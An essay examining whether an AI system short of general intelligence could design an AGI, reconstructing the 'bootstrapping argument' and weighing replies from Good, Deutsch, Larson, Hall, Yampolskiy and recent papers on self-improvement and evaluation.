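# Could a non-general intelligence design a general one? The bootstrapping argument and the replies to it

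## What the question asks: narrow, general, and three meanings of "design"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to learn and carry out roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks. Some people expect AI systems that fall short of AGI to do much, perhaps all, of the work of building it. Others answer that a system without general intelligence cannot produce one that has it, however many times it reuses its own outputs as inputs. This is the bootstrapping argument. Whether it succeeds depends a good deal on what "general" and "design" mean, and people on both sides use these words loosely.

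### Narrow, general and the ground between

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term AGI to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined the term again in 2001 as a title for a book by Ben Goertzel. Both men wanted a contrast with the AI of the time, which was narrow.

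A narrow AI is a system competent only at one task or a bounded family of tasks. The stock example is a chess program. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses Deep Blue, the machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as its model case of progress through specialization. A narrow system can outdo every living person at its task, as a pocket calculator does at arithmetic, but it lacks range. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) remark in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall.

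A system's range of tasks and its skill at them need to be measured separately. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems on both, under the names breadth and depth. The chess engine Stockfish gets the top grade for depth because it outperforms 100% of humans, but it is still classed as narrow. A system is classed as general only if it handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the table of grades with an added column.

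That last requirement is easy to overlook. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, sort rival definitions of AGI partly by whether they require a machine that can do tasks out of the box or one that can learn to do them. A machine might manage the first and fail at the second. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, took a well-educated adult as their standard and scored language models on ten abilities drawn from human psychological testing, each worth ten points. OpenAI's GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. It scored 57% overall, compared with 27% for GPT-4 from 2023. Both models are now old and their totals are of historical interest, but the zero is more relevant here, because designing a new kind of machine presumably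 involves learning things that nobody has written down yet, and a total score hides whether a system can do that.

There is a wide range of systems between a chess engine and AGI. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), they objected to the two-way split between narrow and general in the scheme of Morris and colleagues and proposed five levels instead. The philosopher Susan Schneider calls many of the systems in this range "savant systems", which far exceed people at some things and fail at others that most adults find basic.

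A non-general system is any system or process that falls short of AGI, from a calculator to a broad but patchy language model. The wide term suits this dispute because the bootstrapping argument is interesting only if it also covers systems between narrow AI and AGI. Hardly anyone expects a chess engine to invent AGI, so even a sound argument that narrow AI cannot do it would add little.

### What training is

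Most of the disputed systems between narrow and general are language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given some text, it computes a probability for each word or word fragment that might come next. The model writes by repeatedly adding a likely one to the text and running the function again.

Training is the procedure that sets the numbers. They start out random, so the network's first predictions are worthless. A program then takes passages from a huge collection of human writing and compares the network's prediction at each point with the word the author used. Suppose the passage runs "The capital of France is" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 2%. The program nudges each number in the direction that would have raised that probability, then moves on to the next word. It repeats this across an enormous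 quantity of text, without anyone typing in the rules of grammar or a list of capitals.

Predicting the next word is nominally as narrow a task as playing chess, but doing it well takes considerable knowledge of the world as well as grammar. This is why Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks the task is special. George Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Agüera y Arcas suggests language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity along the way.

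Developers usually add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the system tries something and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the system's numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel cite Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, which describes a learner working out which actions suit which situations "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". The score can be the result of a game, a person's rating, or the number of tests that a piece of code passes. Reinforcement learning needs only some way of recognizing a good answer, whereas next-word training needs a human example of what to write.

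### Three claims about design

People write the training program, choose the text and decide what earns a high score. The procedure finds the numbers, and the abilities reside in the numbers. It is not obvious who, if anyone, designed the result. "We do not understand why we were successful," the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen told Erika Johnson of the University of California, speaking for the field. Since ordinary usage lets "design" cover all of this, talk of AI building AGI tends to run together three claims:

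- (a) Non-general tools help people to build AGI.
- (b) A non-general system designs AGI, with no person supplying the ideas.
- (c) A blind process yields AGI without designing anything.

The bootstrapping argument is an argument against (b). It doesn't apply to (a), where people supply the general intelligence and the tools only have to be useful. Whether it applies to (c) depends on how it is worded. Someone who holds that nothing short of general intelligence can give rise to general intelligence, by any route, also denies (c) and must then explain how evolution produced human beings.

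The line between (a) and (b) is hard to draw. A person who tells a machine to build an AGI has supplied a goal, and if that counted as supplying the ideas, (b) would be false by definition. So (b) should allow people to set the goal and pay for the electricity, but not to choose the approach or tell the system which of its unfinished attempts to keep.

Current research in mathematics and physics illustrates the difference between (a) and (b). In November 2026, AI systems helped to produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem 167 years old. But according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), human researchers "still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies" and interpret the results. If that description is right, even this proof falls under (a). Under (b), the machine would have to find the strategies and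 judge the results itself.

To decide whether a language model designed something, it seems fair to ask whether the winning approach was already in its training text or the system had to come up with it. A stricter critic might say that all the model's ideas come from people, through that text. This is partly true, but human engineers also learn from books, and nobody concludes that their teachers designed their machines.

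### Four cases

A chess engine is narrow on any of the definitions. If it played against itself for a century, it would get better only at chess. The bootstrapping argument looks most obviously right in this case, so the case is a poor test of the argument.

A program that searches for neural network designs generates candidate layouts (how many layers, how they connect), trains each one briefly, scores it, and tries variations on the best. Its range of tasks is about as narrow as the chess engine's, but its output is itself a learning machine, and the definition of narrow AI doesn't limit what a narrow system's product can do. In ordinary use, people decide which layouts the program may consider and which test ranks them, so it is a tool of the kind in (a). If the range of layouts were vastly wider and the search continued without human direction, the program would become a candidate for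 (c). It would still be a poor candidate for (b), because it doesn't represent what an AGI is or why one layout should work better than another.

Language models that write and run code are the contested case. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) describes asking Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, in a single request, to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. Without further help, the model studied the code of the keyboard's two control apps, worked out how to light the keys and take input from the knob, and produced six games. When asked to start a business, it screened 22 ideas and went through the public agendas of 201 city and county governments. When asked to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941, it first produced a version that was accurate but joyless, and it did not notice the problem until Mollick complained.

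These trials come from one user, Mollick, but they are wide-ranging, and he judges Fable 5.2 to be "almost" AGI, or "Jagged AGI". If AGI means roughly the full human range, Fable 5.2 is either a non-general system near the top of the middle ground or a general one with weak spots. The weak spot Mollick found would matter for (b), because a system designing AGI without human ideas would have to notice for itself when a draft is bad.

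We must also decide what counts as the system. Burnell and colleagues would judge a model together with its built-in tools. They admit the awkward consequence that its intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. That software can make a large difference. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar environments and infer the goal without instructions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 62.7% in the organizers' standard setup, and the same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

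The last case, a company of people using all three, is general from the start because it includes people. Morris and colleagues' table has a cell for such arrangements, "General Non-AI", with the example of Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Whatever the company builds falls under (a), even if the machines do 99% of the work. So an AI laboratory's success with AI tools is weak evidence about (b), because it doesn't show whether the tools could have managed alone. To find out, someone would have to take the people away and see whether the work continued.

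### Do general machines already exist?

All this assumes that AGI is still to come. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in February that it is already here, in a *Nature* comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* Their standard is breadth across many domains and real competence within them. It doesn't require perfection, mastery of everything, or a mind that works like a human one, since no person is perfect or universal either. Johnson describes their evidence as three tiers: ordinary conversation and literacy; expert work such as olympiad gold medals and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. They credited the models of the day with the first two. The third looks much closer after November's mathematics, even though people supplied the strategies.

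The four authors concede that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary" (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*), but they think clear cases do not need one. A human being has general intelligence and a pocket calculator does not. Daniel Story, one of the philosophers who criticized the argument in the Daily Nous comments, pointed out that the authors define AGI by what humans can do and then dismiss the demand for bodily skills as a bias toward humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) makes a related complaint, that they move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if the two were the same. I think Story's objection to the definition is sound.

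 It does less damage to the bootstrapping question, since designing an AGI is mostly desk work.

Tim Maudlin made the more fundamental objection that a large enough look-up table could give the right reply to anything a person typed, yet nobody would call the table intelligent, only the people who programmed it. Good behavior alone therefore cannot establish intelligence, because how the behavior came about is also part of the evidence. Outputs are enough to settle the narrower question of what a system can produce. But the table also illustrates a suspicion behind the bootstrapping argument, which is that if it printed a working design for AGI, someone would have had to put the design in.

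Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that the question has a yes-or-no answer. They take intelligence to be the capacity to achieve goals in environments by using information, and a system is more general the wider its range of goals and environments. But there are many kinds of goals and environments and no principled way to weight them, so one scoring model will give a system 3.56 and another, equally plausible, will give it a very different score. The problem is worse for AI because its abilities are so uneven, with superhuman insight and strange blunders sometimes occurring in the same field. On this view, neither a bizarre mistake nor a high IQ score settles whether a system has general intelligence.

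Goldfeder and colleagues go further and deny that humans are general. They say Magnus Carlsen is good at chess only by human standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Whatever the right name for it, people are arguing about a machine with roughly the human range of abilities.

Much of the remaining disagreement is over how to treat gaps in a system's abilities. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) strictly requires a system to match a well-educated adult across the whole profile of abilities, which the systems in the 2025 study fail to do. The same systems meet the standard of Chen and colleagues, who ask for enough breadth and depth. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, did not help resolve the disagreement when they announced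 in September 2026 that AGI was here, because, as AGI Society noted, neither gave a definition or a test.

If Chen and colleagues are right, people with non-general tools have already built a general machine, so (a) has happened. Whether (c) has happened too depends on how much of the credit belongs to training. Meaning (b) has not happened, because people supplied the ideas. But it would matter much less from now on, because the next designer could be a general machine, and the bootstrapping argument gives no reason why one general machine could not design another.

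If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that there is no sharp line between narrow and general intelligence, the claim that "a non-general system cannot cross the line" has no definite meaning. Before anyone could assess the bootstrapping argument, its defenders would have to restate it by naming the abilities that designing an AGI requires and explaining why a system that lacks them could not acquire them.

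## The bootstrapping argument, premise by premise

Nobody seems to have published a canonical statement of the bootstrapping argument, so the version below is reconstructed from four sources. They are Yampolskiy's *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015), which surveys the limits on programs that rewrite themselves, Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007), the December 2025 essay *The Prospect of AGI*, and the views of Erik Larson, the computer scientist who wrote *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. The argument doesn't appear in these words in any of them, and Hall ultimately disagrees with it.

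1. A non-general system turns inputs of a certain kind into outputs of a certain kind.
2. Feeding its outputs back in as inputs never takes the system outside that range.
3. A design for AGI lies outside the range.
4. So no number of rounds will produce a design for AGI.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth. If the system starts inside its range, then by (2) the first round's outputs are inside it too. Those outputs are the inputs to the second round, so the second round's outputs are also inside the range, and so on for a billion rounds.

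The hard part is defining the range. For a chess engine, it is chess moves. The engine never outputs anything else, and a design for AGI is not a chess move, so the argument succeeds. For a language model, the obvious range is text. Premise (2) is still true, because the model only writes text, but (3) is false, because the source code of an AGI would be text. A defender could shrink the range to the texts this model would write if it ran on its own outputs forever. That makes (2) true by definition, but (3) then becomes the claim that the model will never write a design for AGI, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. The defender needs a range that we can describe without knowing what the system will do, and that still excludes designs for AGI.

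Yampolskiy's attempt at a formal proof has the same problem. He imagines a program that cannot solve problems of a certain difficulty. Suppose it rewrites itself and then solves one. The rewriting could count as part of the solution, so the program was able to solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption. But "cannot" has two meanings. A woman who doesn't know Japanese cannot read a Tokyo newspaper today, though she could after some years of study. If the program merely cannot solve the problem today, it can rewrite itself and solve the problem next week without contradiction. If it cannot solve the problem even after any amount of rewriting, the proof assumes its conclusion. Yampolskiy himself writes that the "fundamental open problem" of the field is whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one.

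### When repetition is a trap

Mathematicians call a set closed under an operation if applying the operation to its members never leads outside the set. The even numbers are closed under addition, since 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). Someone who starts with 2 and 4 and keeps adding can produce new numbers forever without reaching 7. According to premise (2), non-general systems are closed under design in the same way, so they can keep designing new systems without ever designing a general one.

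Some very simple operations are not. A NAND gate, a basic component of computer chips, takes two inputs that are each 0 or 1. It outputs 0 if both are 1, and otherwise outputs 1. A Boolean function is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to every combination of such inputs. Two inputs have four combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible functions.

Suppose we start a pile containing only x and y. In each round we put every pair in the pile through a NAND gate, including each item paired with itself, and add the results to the pile. The first round adds "not x", "not y" and "not both", for a total of five functions. The second round brings the pile to ten, including "x and y" and "x or y". The third brings it to sixteen, which is every Boolean function of two inputs. More inputs need more rounds, but copies of this one gate can still compute every Boolean function.

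If we use "and" and "or" gates instead, the pile stops growing after one round, at four functions, and "not x" never appears. Switching an input from 0 to 1 can never switch the output of either gate from 1 to 0, and the same is true of any circuit made only of these gates. Such a circuit therefore can't compute "not x", which switches from 1 to 0 when x switches from 0 to 1. Yet an "and" gate looks no more limited than a NAND gate.

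So knowing that each step is limited doesn't tell us how far the steps can go. To show that a process cannot reach some target, we need an invariant, which is a property that the starting materials have, that every round preserves, and that the target lacks. Evenness is the invariant for the sums. Yampolskiy gives the example of a supercompiler, which rewrites programs to run faster without changing what they compute. If we apply it to its own code, it might become 20% faster, then another 3%, and after a few more rounds it stops improving. The invariant is what the program computes, so no number of rounds will make it compute anything new.

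*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) gives a closure result for self-modifying programs, but it doesn't help the bootstrapping argument. Under this result, a program that rewrites itself by computable steps can reach only decision procedures that are computable given whatever outside help it had at the start. If an AGI can run on an ordinary computer, it is computable, so this range includes it. The paper describes the result as an upper bound and states that it does not mean "capability cannot grow".

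Anyone who defends both premises (2) and (3) therefore has to name an invariant. In *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* (Mind Matters, 2019), Eric Holloway proposes information, because processing a dataset cannot increase the information it contains about something else. Others propose the kind of reasoning a system uses.

### The ladder of reasoning

*The Prospect of AGI* argues that nobody can reason their way from a stricter kind of reasoning to a more general kind. Its author had already made the case at length in *AI and the Structure of Reasoning* (2023), which distinguishes three kinds:

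- Deduction applies known rules to known facts. If all men are mortal and Socrates is a man, then Socrates must be mortal. The conclusion is certain if the premises are true.
- Induction goes from facts to a rule. Someone who has seen a thousand white swans infers that all swans are white. This is likely at best, and a single black swan refutes it.
- Abduction goes from facts to an explanation. Induction can find a rule for how far a dropped ball falls in a given time, but it takes abduction to suggest why the ball falls.

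The philosopher Charles Peirce thought that only abduction introduces new ideas. The 2023 essay argues that this is too strong, because the quadratic formula was new when Brahmagupta wrote it down in 628, even though it follows from the rules of algebra. The essay still ranks deduction, induction and abduction by generality, with deduction as the least general, and suggests that people may also have something more general than abduction, called Invention.

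The evidence for the ladder is that no rung can justify itself. Lewis Carroll pointed out in 1895 that a deductive argument for deduction will not persuade anyone who has not already accepted deduction. David Hume argued that we cannot justify induction by its past success, because this assumes that the past is a guide to the future. Scott Aaronson tells a joke about a planet whose inhabitants believe in anti-induction, so they expect whatever has happened before not to happen again. They are starving, and when a visitor asks why they keep it up, they answer that it never worked before. A later addition to the essay suggests that abduction can justify induction, because unchanging mechanisms are the best explanation of the regularities we observe. So each kind of reasoning gets its support from the one above it.

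I think this is a reasonable account of justification, but the essay's conclusion that "No deductive system could have come up with induction" doesn't follow from it.

A process can produce something without being able to prove that the result is reliable. Every inductive AI so far runs on hardware that only applies fixed rules to the numbers it receives, which is deduction by the essay's own definition. Next-word training consists entirely of arithmetic, yet it produces a system that generalizes from examples. People wrote the training procedure, so this isn't an example of a deductive system discovering induction by itself. But it does show that "uses only deduction" is not an invariant, because a machine can follow rules at every step and end up doing induction.

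The essay is right that the rule-based AI of the 1970s did not turn itself into machine learning and that people had to make the change. This is good evidence about those programs, but rather weak evidence about all possible programs. The essay also concedes that evolution might have "chanced upon" the next kind of intelligence by trial and error, as it did ours. So even on this account a blind process can climb the ladder, which is claim (c) from the previous section, and the argument rules out at most climbing it by deliberate reasoning.

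*The Prospect of AGI* adds an argument for readers who distrust philosophy. Thucydides and Sun Tzu reasoned roughly as well as we do. The more than 100 billion people who have lived have accumulated a great deal of knowledge but have not made their own brains more intelligent. If people have not managed this, the argument goes, there is little reason to expect that an AI less intelligent than a person could.

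For most of history nobody could do much to a brain except educate it. A program is far easier to experiment on. Yampolskiy points out, for example, that a machine can copy software instantly and edit its code much faster than anyone can edit DNA. The people in this example also already had general intelligence. Their failure may show that general intelligence isn't enough for self-improvement, but it tells us little about whether a system without general intelligence could build one that has it.

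### Larson on induction and abduction

Larson divides the history of AI by the same three kinds of reasoning. In Mind Matters' *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation*, a 2021 interview, he says the field first tried deduction, by writing rules, and then switched to induction around 2000, when the web supplied enough data. He says nobody knows how to program abduction, which people use in conversation or on a trip to buy milk. He thinks more data will not help, because induction handles exceptions badly and anything new is an exception.

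His best example is Copernicus. When Copernicus put the sun at the center, astronomers had spent centuries patching the earth-centered model, which at first predicted the planets' movements better than his did. A system that fitted curves to the available data would have improved the wrong model. Fitting existing data more closely can therefore lead away from a better theory, which would matter a great deal if AGI needs a new theory of intelligence.

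It is less clear that today's systems are confined to induction. Larson may still be right that nobody knows how to program abduction, but training can produce abilities that nobody knows how to program. GPT-6 Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 may be an example, since guessing a hidden goal that would explain the observations looks like abduction. In the 2025 Mind Matters article *Wide AI, While Still Just Automation, Is a Genuine Advance*, Larson calls language models "induction engines, not minds", and he could say the same of Astra. But that would be a claim about how the system arrives at its guesses. The bootstrapping argument is about which guesses it can arrive at, and a correct design for AGI would be just as useful if a machine got it by induction.

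In the 2025 article, Larson also proposes a different invariant, which is that every AI system begins with a representation and a specification. The representation puts the problem into a form that a computer can handle, and the specification fixes the steps that operate on it. Deep Blue had a tree of chess positions and a method of searching it. These choices make the system work, but they also confine it to its domain, which is why Deep Blue couldn't play checkers.

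Larson's argument is convincing for Deep Blue. But a language model represents text, broken into fragments, and people write programs and scientific papers as text, so that representation can express a design for AGI. Larson also holds that if engineers can represent and specify a problem, they have already narrowed it. If that rules out general intelligence, it does so for every computer program, including those written by people, and the question of whether a narrow system could design AGI would not arise.

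Peter Voss, who runs an AI company, defends a more modest claim in *No, you can’t get from Narrow AI to AGI* (Towards Data Science). He thinks narrow AI is "highly unlikely to directly lead to AGI" because narrow systems have incompatible designs and developers cannot simply add missing features such as real-time learning. This may be good advice for engineers, but it concerns extending a narrow system until it becomes general. A narrow system could remain narrow and still produce a design for a different system.

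### The bootstrap fallacy

Hall reports that many people in AI and cognitive science spoke of a "bootstrap fallacy", the mistake of believing that a machine could improve itself without limit. Their view came from decades of learning programs, including AM and Eurisko, that started well and then stalled. Despite the similar name, this claim is different from the bootstrapping argument.

Unlimited self-improvement and reaching AGI are separate matters. A machine might improve itself up to human level and then stop. It would have reached AGI, and the skeptics about unlimited improvement would still be right. Or perhaps only machines that are already general can improve without limit. Then the bootstrapping argument could be sound, and the bootstrap fallacy might not be a fallacy. Hall similarly argues that if people can build a machine as intelligent as themselves, that machine could build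 another equal, but it doesn't follow that either can improve without limit.

He calls the hypothetical ability to improve without limit "universality". Two of the arguments he reports against it also bear on the bootstrapping argument.

The argument from animals starts with chimpanzees, which can learn but "will never create even a chimp-level AI". There is a ceiling on the concepts they can form. People may have one too, since they learn rapidly in childhood and then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world. No known intelligence improves itself in a runaway fashion, so anyone who thinks this is possible has to explain how it would work. I find chimpanzees a persuasive illustration that a creature can be clever in many ways and never come close to building an AI, however long it has. But we can't infer from them where the ceiling lies for a machine with quite different strengths,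 such as the ability to write code, which chimpanzees lack.

The argument from inductive bias starts from the fact that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, so a learner has to favor some over others, perhaps by preferring straight lines. This preference is its inductive bias. A strong bias makes learning fast when it suits the problem, but it restricts what the system can learn, and the system may get stuck on a solution that no small change improves. A weak bias avoids this but makes learning too slow to be useful on any problem of interesting size. So any useful learner must be limited in what it can learn.

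Hall replies by pointing to the scientific community. An individual scientist can spend a career with the wrong bias, but thousands of scientists with different biases can together search for one that fits. He concludes that universality is possible and that the scientific community is an example of it, although he allows that the average individual may fall just short. If so, a community can have an ability that most of its members lack, much as a circuit can compute functions that no single gate can.

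Hall's reply doesn't show that a community of non-general machines could do what his scientists do, because the scientists are people, who have general intelligence in the ordinary sense even if they lack universality. Such machines could try out different biases, but the community would also have to identify which one works.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) raises a similar worry about optimization: "What is the gradient from Newtonian mechanics to general relativity?" Training works by small, score-raising steps, and there may be no series of such steps from one theory to the other. The paper accepts that optimization can produce unexpected abilities within a prescribed space of possibilities, but asks how it would produce a new conceptual framework. One possible reply is that the space may be large enough to contain the framework already, since general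 relativity can be written as a string of symbols, though the system would still have to find it.

### A program that prints every program

A thought experiment shows how much the finding matters. Suppose a program prints every possible string of bits in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000 and so on. The program has no intelligence of any kind, and a beginner could write it in a few lines. It produces each string by adding one to the previous string or, once it has printed every string of the current length, by starting again with a string of zeros one bit longer. It therefore works entirely by feeding its outputs back as inputs.

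Every computer program is a string of bits, so if an AGI can be written as a program, a system that prints every string of bits will eventually print that program, given enough time and paper. Premise (3) is false for this system, because its range includes a design for AGI, along with every other program and many useless strings. It is therefore logically possible for a system without general intelligence to output a design for AGI.

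The problem is that there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, because each bit can take two values, and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 strings of 1 to n bits. A hundred bits encode only about thirteen characters of ordinary text. A machine that printed a billion billion strings per second would need about 80,000 years to print every string up to that length, and each additional bit would double the time.

In 1950 Alan Turing guessed that sixty programmers might write an adult mind in fifty years, which comes to about a billion bits. Hall thinks this estimate was probably too low. The number of possible billion-bit strings has about 301 million digits. Turing's alternative was to write a much simpler "child machine" and educate it. Yampolskiy speculates that brute force might find the smallest program able to start the process if that program is very small. It would have to be, because even the number of possible 1,000-bit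 strings has 302 digits.

These figures assume that only one string of the right length works. If one in a million works, a random search needs about a million tries, however long the strings are. Nobody knows what fraction of strings would produce an AGI, but it is presumably tiny, since almost all strings of bits do nothing useful.

Printing the string doesn't give anyone a design, because even if the AGI is certain to be in the list, someone still has to find it. The position of an n-bit program in the list is a number of about n bits, so specifying the position takes as much information as writing the program. Whoever picks out the right entry supplies that information, and the printer supplies none of it. In the previous section's terms, the printer satisfies claim (c), that a blind process yields AGI, but falls far short of (b), that a non-general system designs one.

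### Finding the right one and recognizing it

A bootstrapping system therefore has to narrow the search and recognize success, and a better test for success can also narrow the search. Suppose we could check each bit of a program separately. Each bit would need at most two tries, so a billion-bit program would take at most two billion, which a computer could run quickly. No such test exists for AGI, and half of an AGI program might do nothing at all. But any test that detects partial progress makes the search easier, while a system that can recognize only a finished AGI has almost nothing to guide it.

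Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, examine how well a machine can recognize an improvement. They define a gate as a program that takes a proposed update and always answers "accept" or "reject", and they prove that no gate can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. In their simplest case, an update is an improvement if it outputs 1 where the current program outputs 0. Suppose an update contains a copy of the gate and runs that copy on the update itself. The update outputs 0 if the gate accepts it and 1 if the gate rejects it, so either answer is wrong.

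Setting limits protects the gate from the trick, but adding randomness or hiding its code does not. If the gate considers a finite list of proposals and gives each one a fixed amount of time, it can test them all and pick one that scores better. The trick requires a proposal to run the gate's whole check inside itself, and no proposal can do so because checking the list takes longer than any single proposal is allowed to run.

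This guarantee covers only the score that the gate measures. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs in which every update raises the measured score and lowers the real one. For example, a program might solve all ten of its tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes it solve one more task within the limit and lose the ability to solve another. After five updates, the measured score is 5, but the number of tasks the program can solve given enough time has fallen from 10 to 5. This can happen without cheating, because the program was already too slow on the lost tasks for them to count towards its measured score.

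The impossibility theorem rules out a gate that is right about every possible update, but a system trying to build an AGI needs to be right only about the updates on one successful path. Its gate could accept only updates it can prove are improvements. Such a gate would miss infinitely many real improvements, but it would never accept a false one, and it might accept enough to reach AGI. Moser and colleagues say that their theorems don't imply that self-improvement cannot occur.

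*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows that a system with limited resources cannot, in general, certify that it or its successor is an AGI, because the definition covers tasks that nobody has tried yet. People have limited resources too, and they cannot agree on whether today's models are general. This doesn't imply that they are unable to build an AGI, since they could build one without being able to certify it.

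The practical difficulty of judging improvements is more serious. Yampolskiy asks how a system should compare two successors when one is better at chess and the other at poker, and how it could test for intelligence above its own level. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) observe in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* that AI has made proposals extremely easy to produce, so the bottleneck is now deciding which ones are good. If the same family of models makes the proposal, sets the target and judges the result, a rising score might only reflect increasing agreement among the models' outputs. But an experiment or a proof checker can also reveal a system's errors, without a human judge. These are external signals, meaning information from outside the system, and premise (2) doesn't cover systems that receive them. Zenil and colleagues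 describe their thesis as "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem", and the conclusion of the bootstrapping argument should be equally limited.

I think the best form of the argument starts from the premise that working designs for AGI are a minute fraction of the designs a machine could write down. To find one, a system has to make proposals that are far better than chance and recognize when a proposal is an improvement, even if nobody has written a test for that kind of improvement. A non-general system can do both in areas where it is competent, but will do them badly elsewhere. If designing an AGI repeatedly requires judgment in areas where the system has none, the system will stall or keep raising its score without getting closer to an AGI, unless something external corrects it.

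The last step depends mostly on whether its "if" condition holds. Chess engines clearly lack the necessary judgment. Calling a broad but patchy language model "non-general" doesn't settle whether it lacks that judgment too, because the label means only that the model has gaps, not that they would matter in designing an AGI.

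## Whether designing a general intelligence takes general intelligence

Someone who wants the bootstrapping argument to cover language models can claim that only a general intelligence could design an AGI. Any serious gap in a model's abilities would then make it non-general, and so unable to design an AGI. People who conclude that a system can't build AGI because it isn't general need this premise or something close to it, but they seldom argue for it.

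### One activity among many

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the ultraintelligent machine would be better at it than people are and could design an even better machine. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

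Good infers that a machine with every intellectual ability could design better machines, but he uses only its skill at design. His argument would work equally well for a machine that beat people at design and was hopeless at law and poetry. It therefore doesn't support the converse premise of the bootstrapping argument, that whatever can design an AGI must be able to do everything else too.

Good didn't clearly reject it either, and his picture of the designer changed over the years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959), a machine only had to be "good enough" before people set it to designing a better one. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), the designer is an educated genius, which is about as general as a designer can be. He thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine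 with a baby's intelligence would cost many times as much, and "the baby Newton" would cost only a small percentage more than that. People would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

Whether a specialist could design a general intelligence depends on whether machine design is one activity or many under a single name. Chess is a compact skill, whereas governing a country draws on so many skills that nobody would entrust it to a specialist. Good's 1965 monograph gives some idea of how broad AGI design is. It covers communication theory, information retrieval, nerve cells, the meaning of words, and tiny radio transmitters as a substitute for wiring. That range is broad but well short of the full human one, since none of these topics requires the ability to console a friend or follow a film.

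Good also thought that although the machine would have to handle meaning, its designers might not need a detailed knowledge of semantics, because an artificial neural network with the right settings would "largely take care of it". This guess has held up for language models, whose builders don't program in the meanings of words. A designer needs a procedure that will produce the abilities, which is different from having or understanding them.

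Someone still has to devise the procedure. Good expected this to take speculation, theory and experiment, with speculation the largest part early on. He was less in awe of speculation than most people. He pointed out that many chess ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master, and thought something similar was true of other kinds of thinking.

### Deutsch's case for the premise

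David Deutsch, the Oxford physicist who founded quantum computation, thinks narrow AI cannot do this creative part. He still argues, in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks* (abridged version at Oxford Martin School, 2012), that AGI must be possible, because a general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object, including a brain. He thinks we only lack the program.

The program would need what Deutsch calls explanatory universality, the ability to create any explanation that can be created. He argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people have it. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that a brain can run any program, subject to limits of speed and memory that technology can raise. If some idea were permanently beyond us, the obstacle would therefore have to be in how we form ideas. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, Deutsch thinks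 that we form them by guessing and then criticizing the guesses, and that we can guess about anything. In *The Deutsch Files III*, a 2024 interview with Naval, he says that an engineer driving to work can wonder whether wings should be made of paper and reject the idea before arriving. A process that improves airplanes by small changes, each of which has to fly, can't jump to a design that different.

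Deutsch then argues that nobody can specify this ability the way programmers specify a program's other attributes, a claim central to *Creative blocks*. Someone who orders a temperature converter can say which output should go with which input. Now suppose they order a program to produce a new explanation of dark matter, the unseen mass that astronomers infer from its gravity. If the customer lists the acceptable explanations, none will be new, because the customer has already thought of them. Without the list, the programmers have no outputs to aim at.

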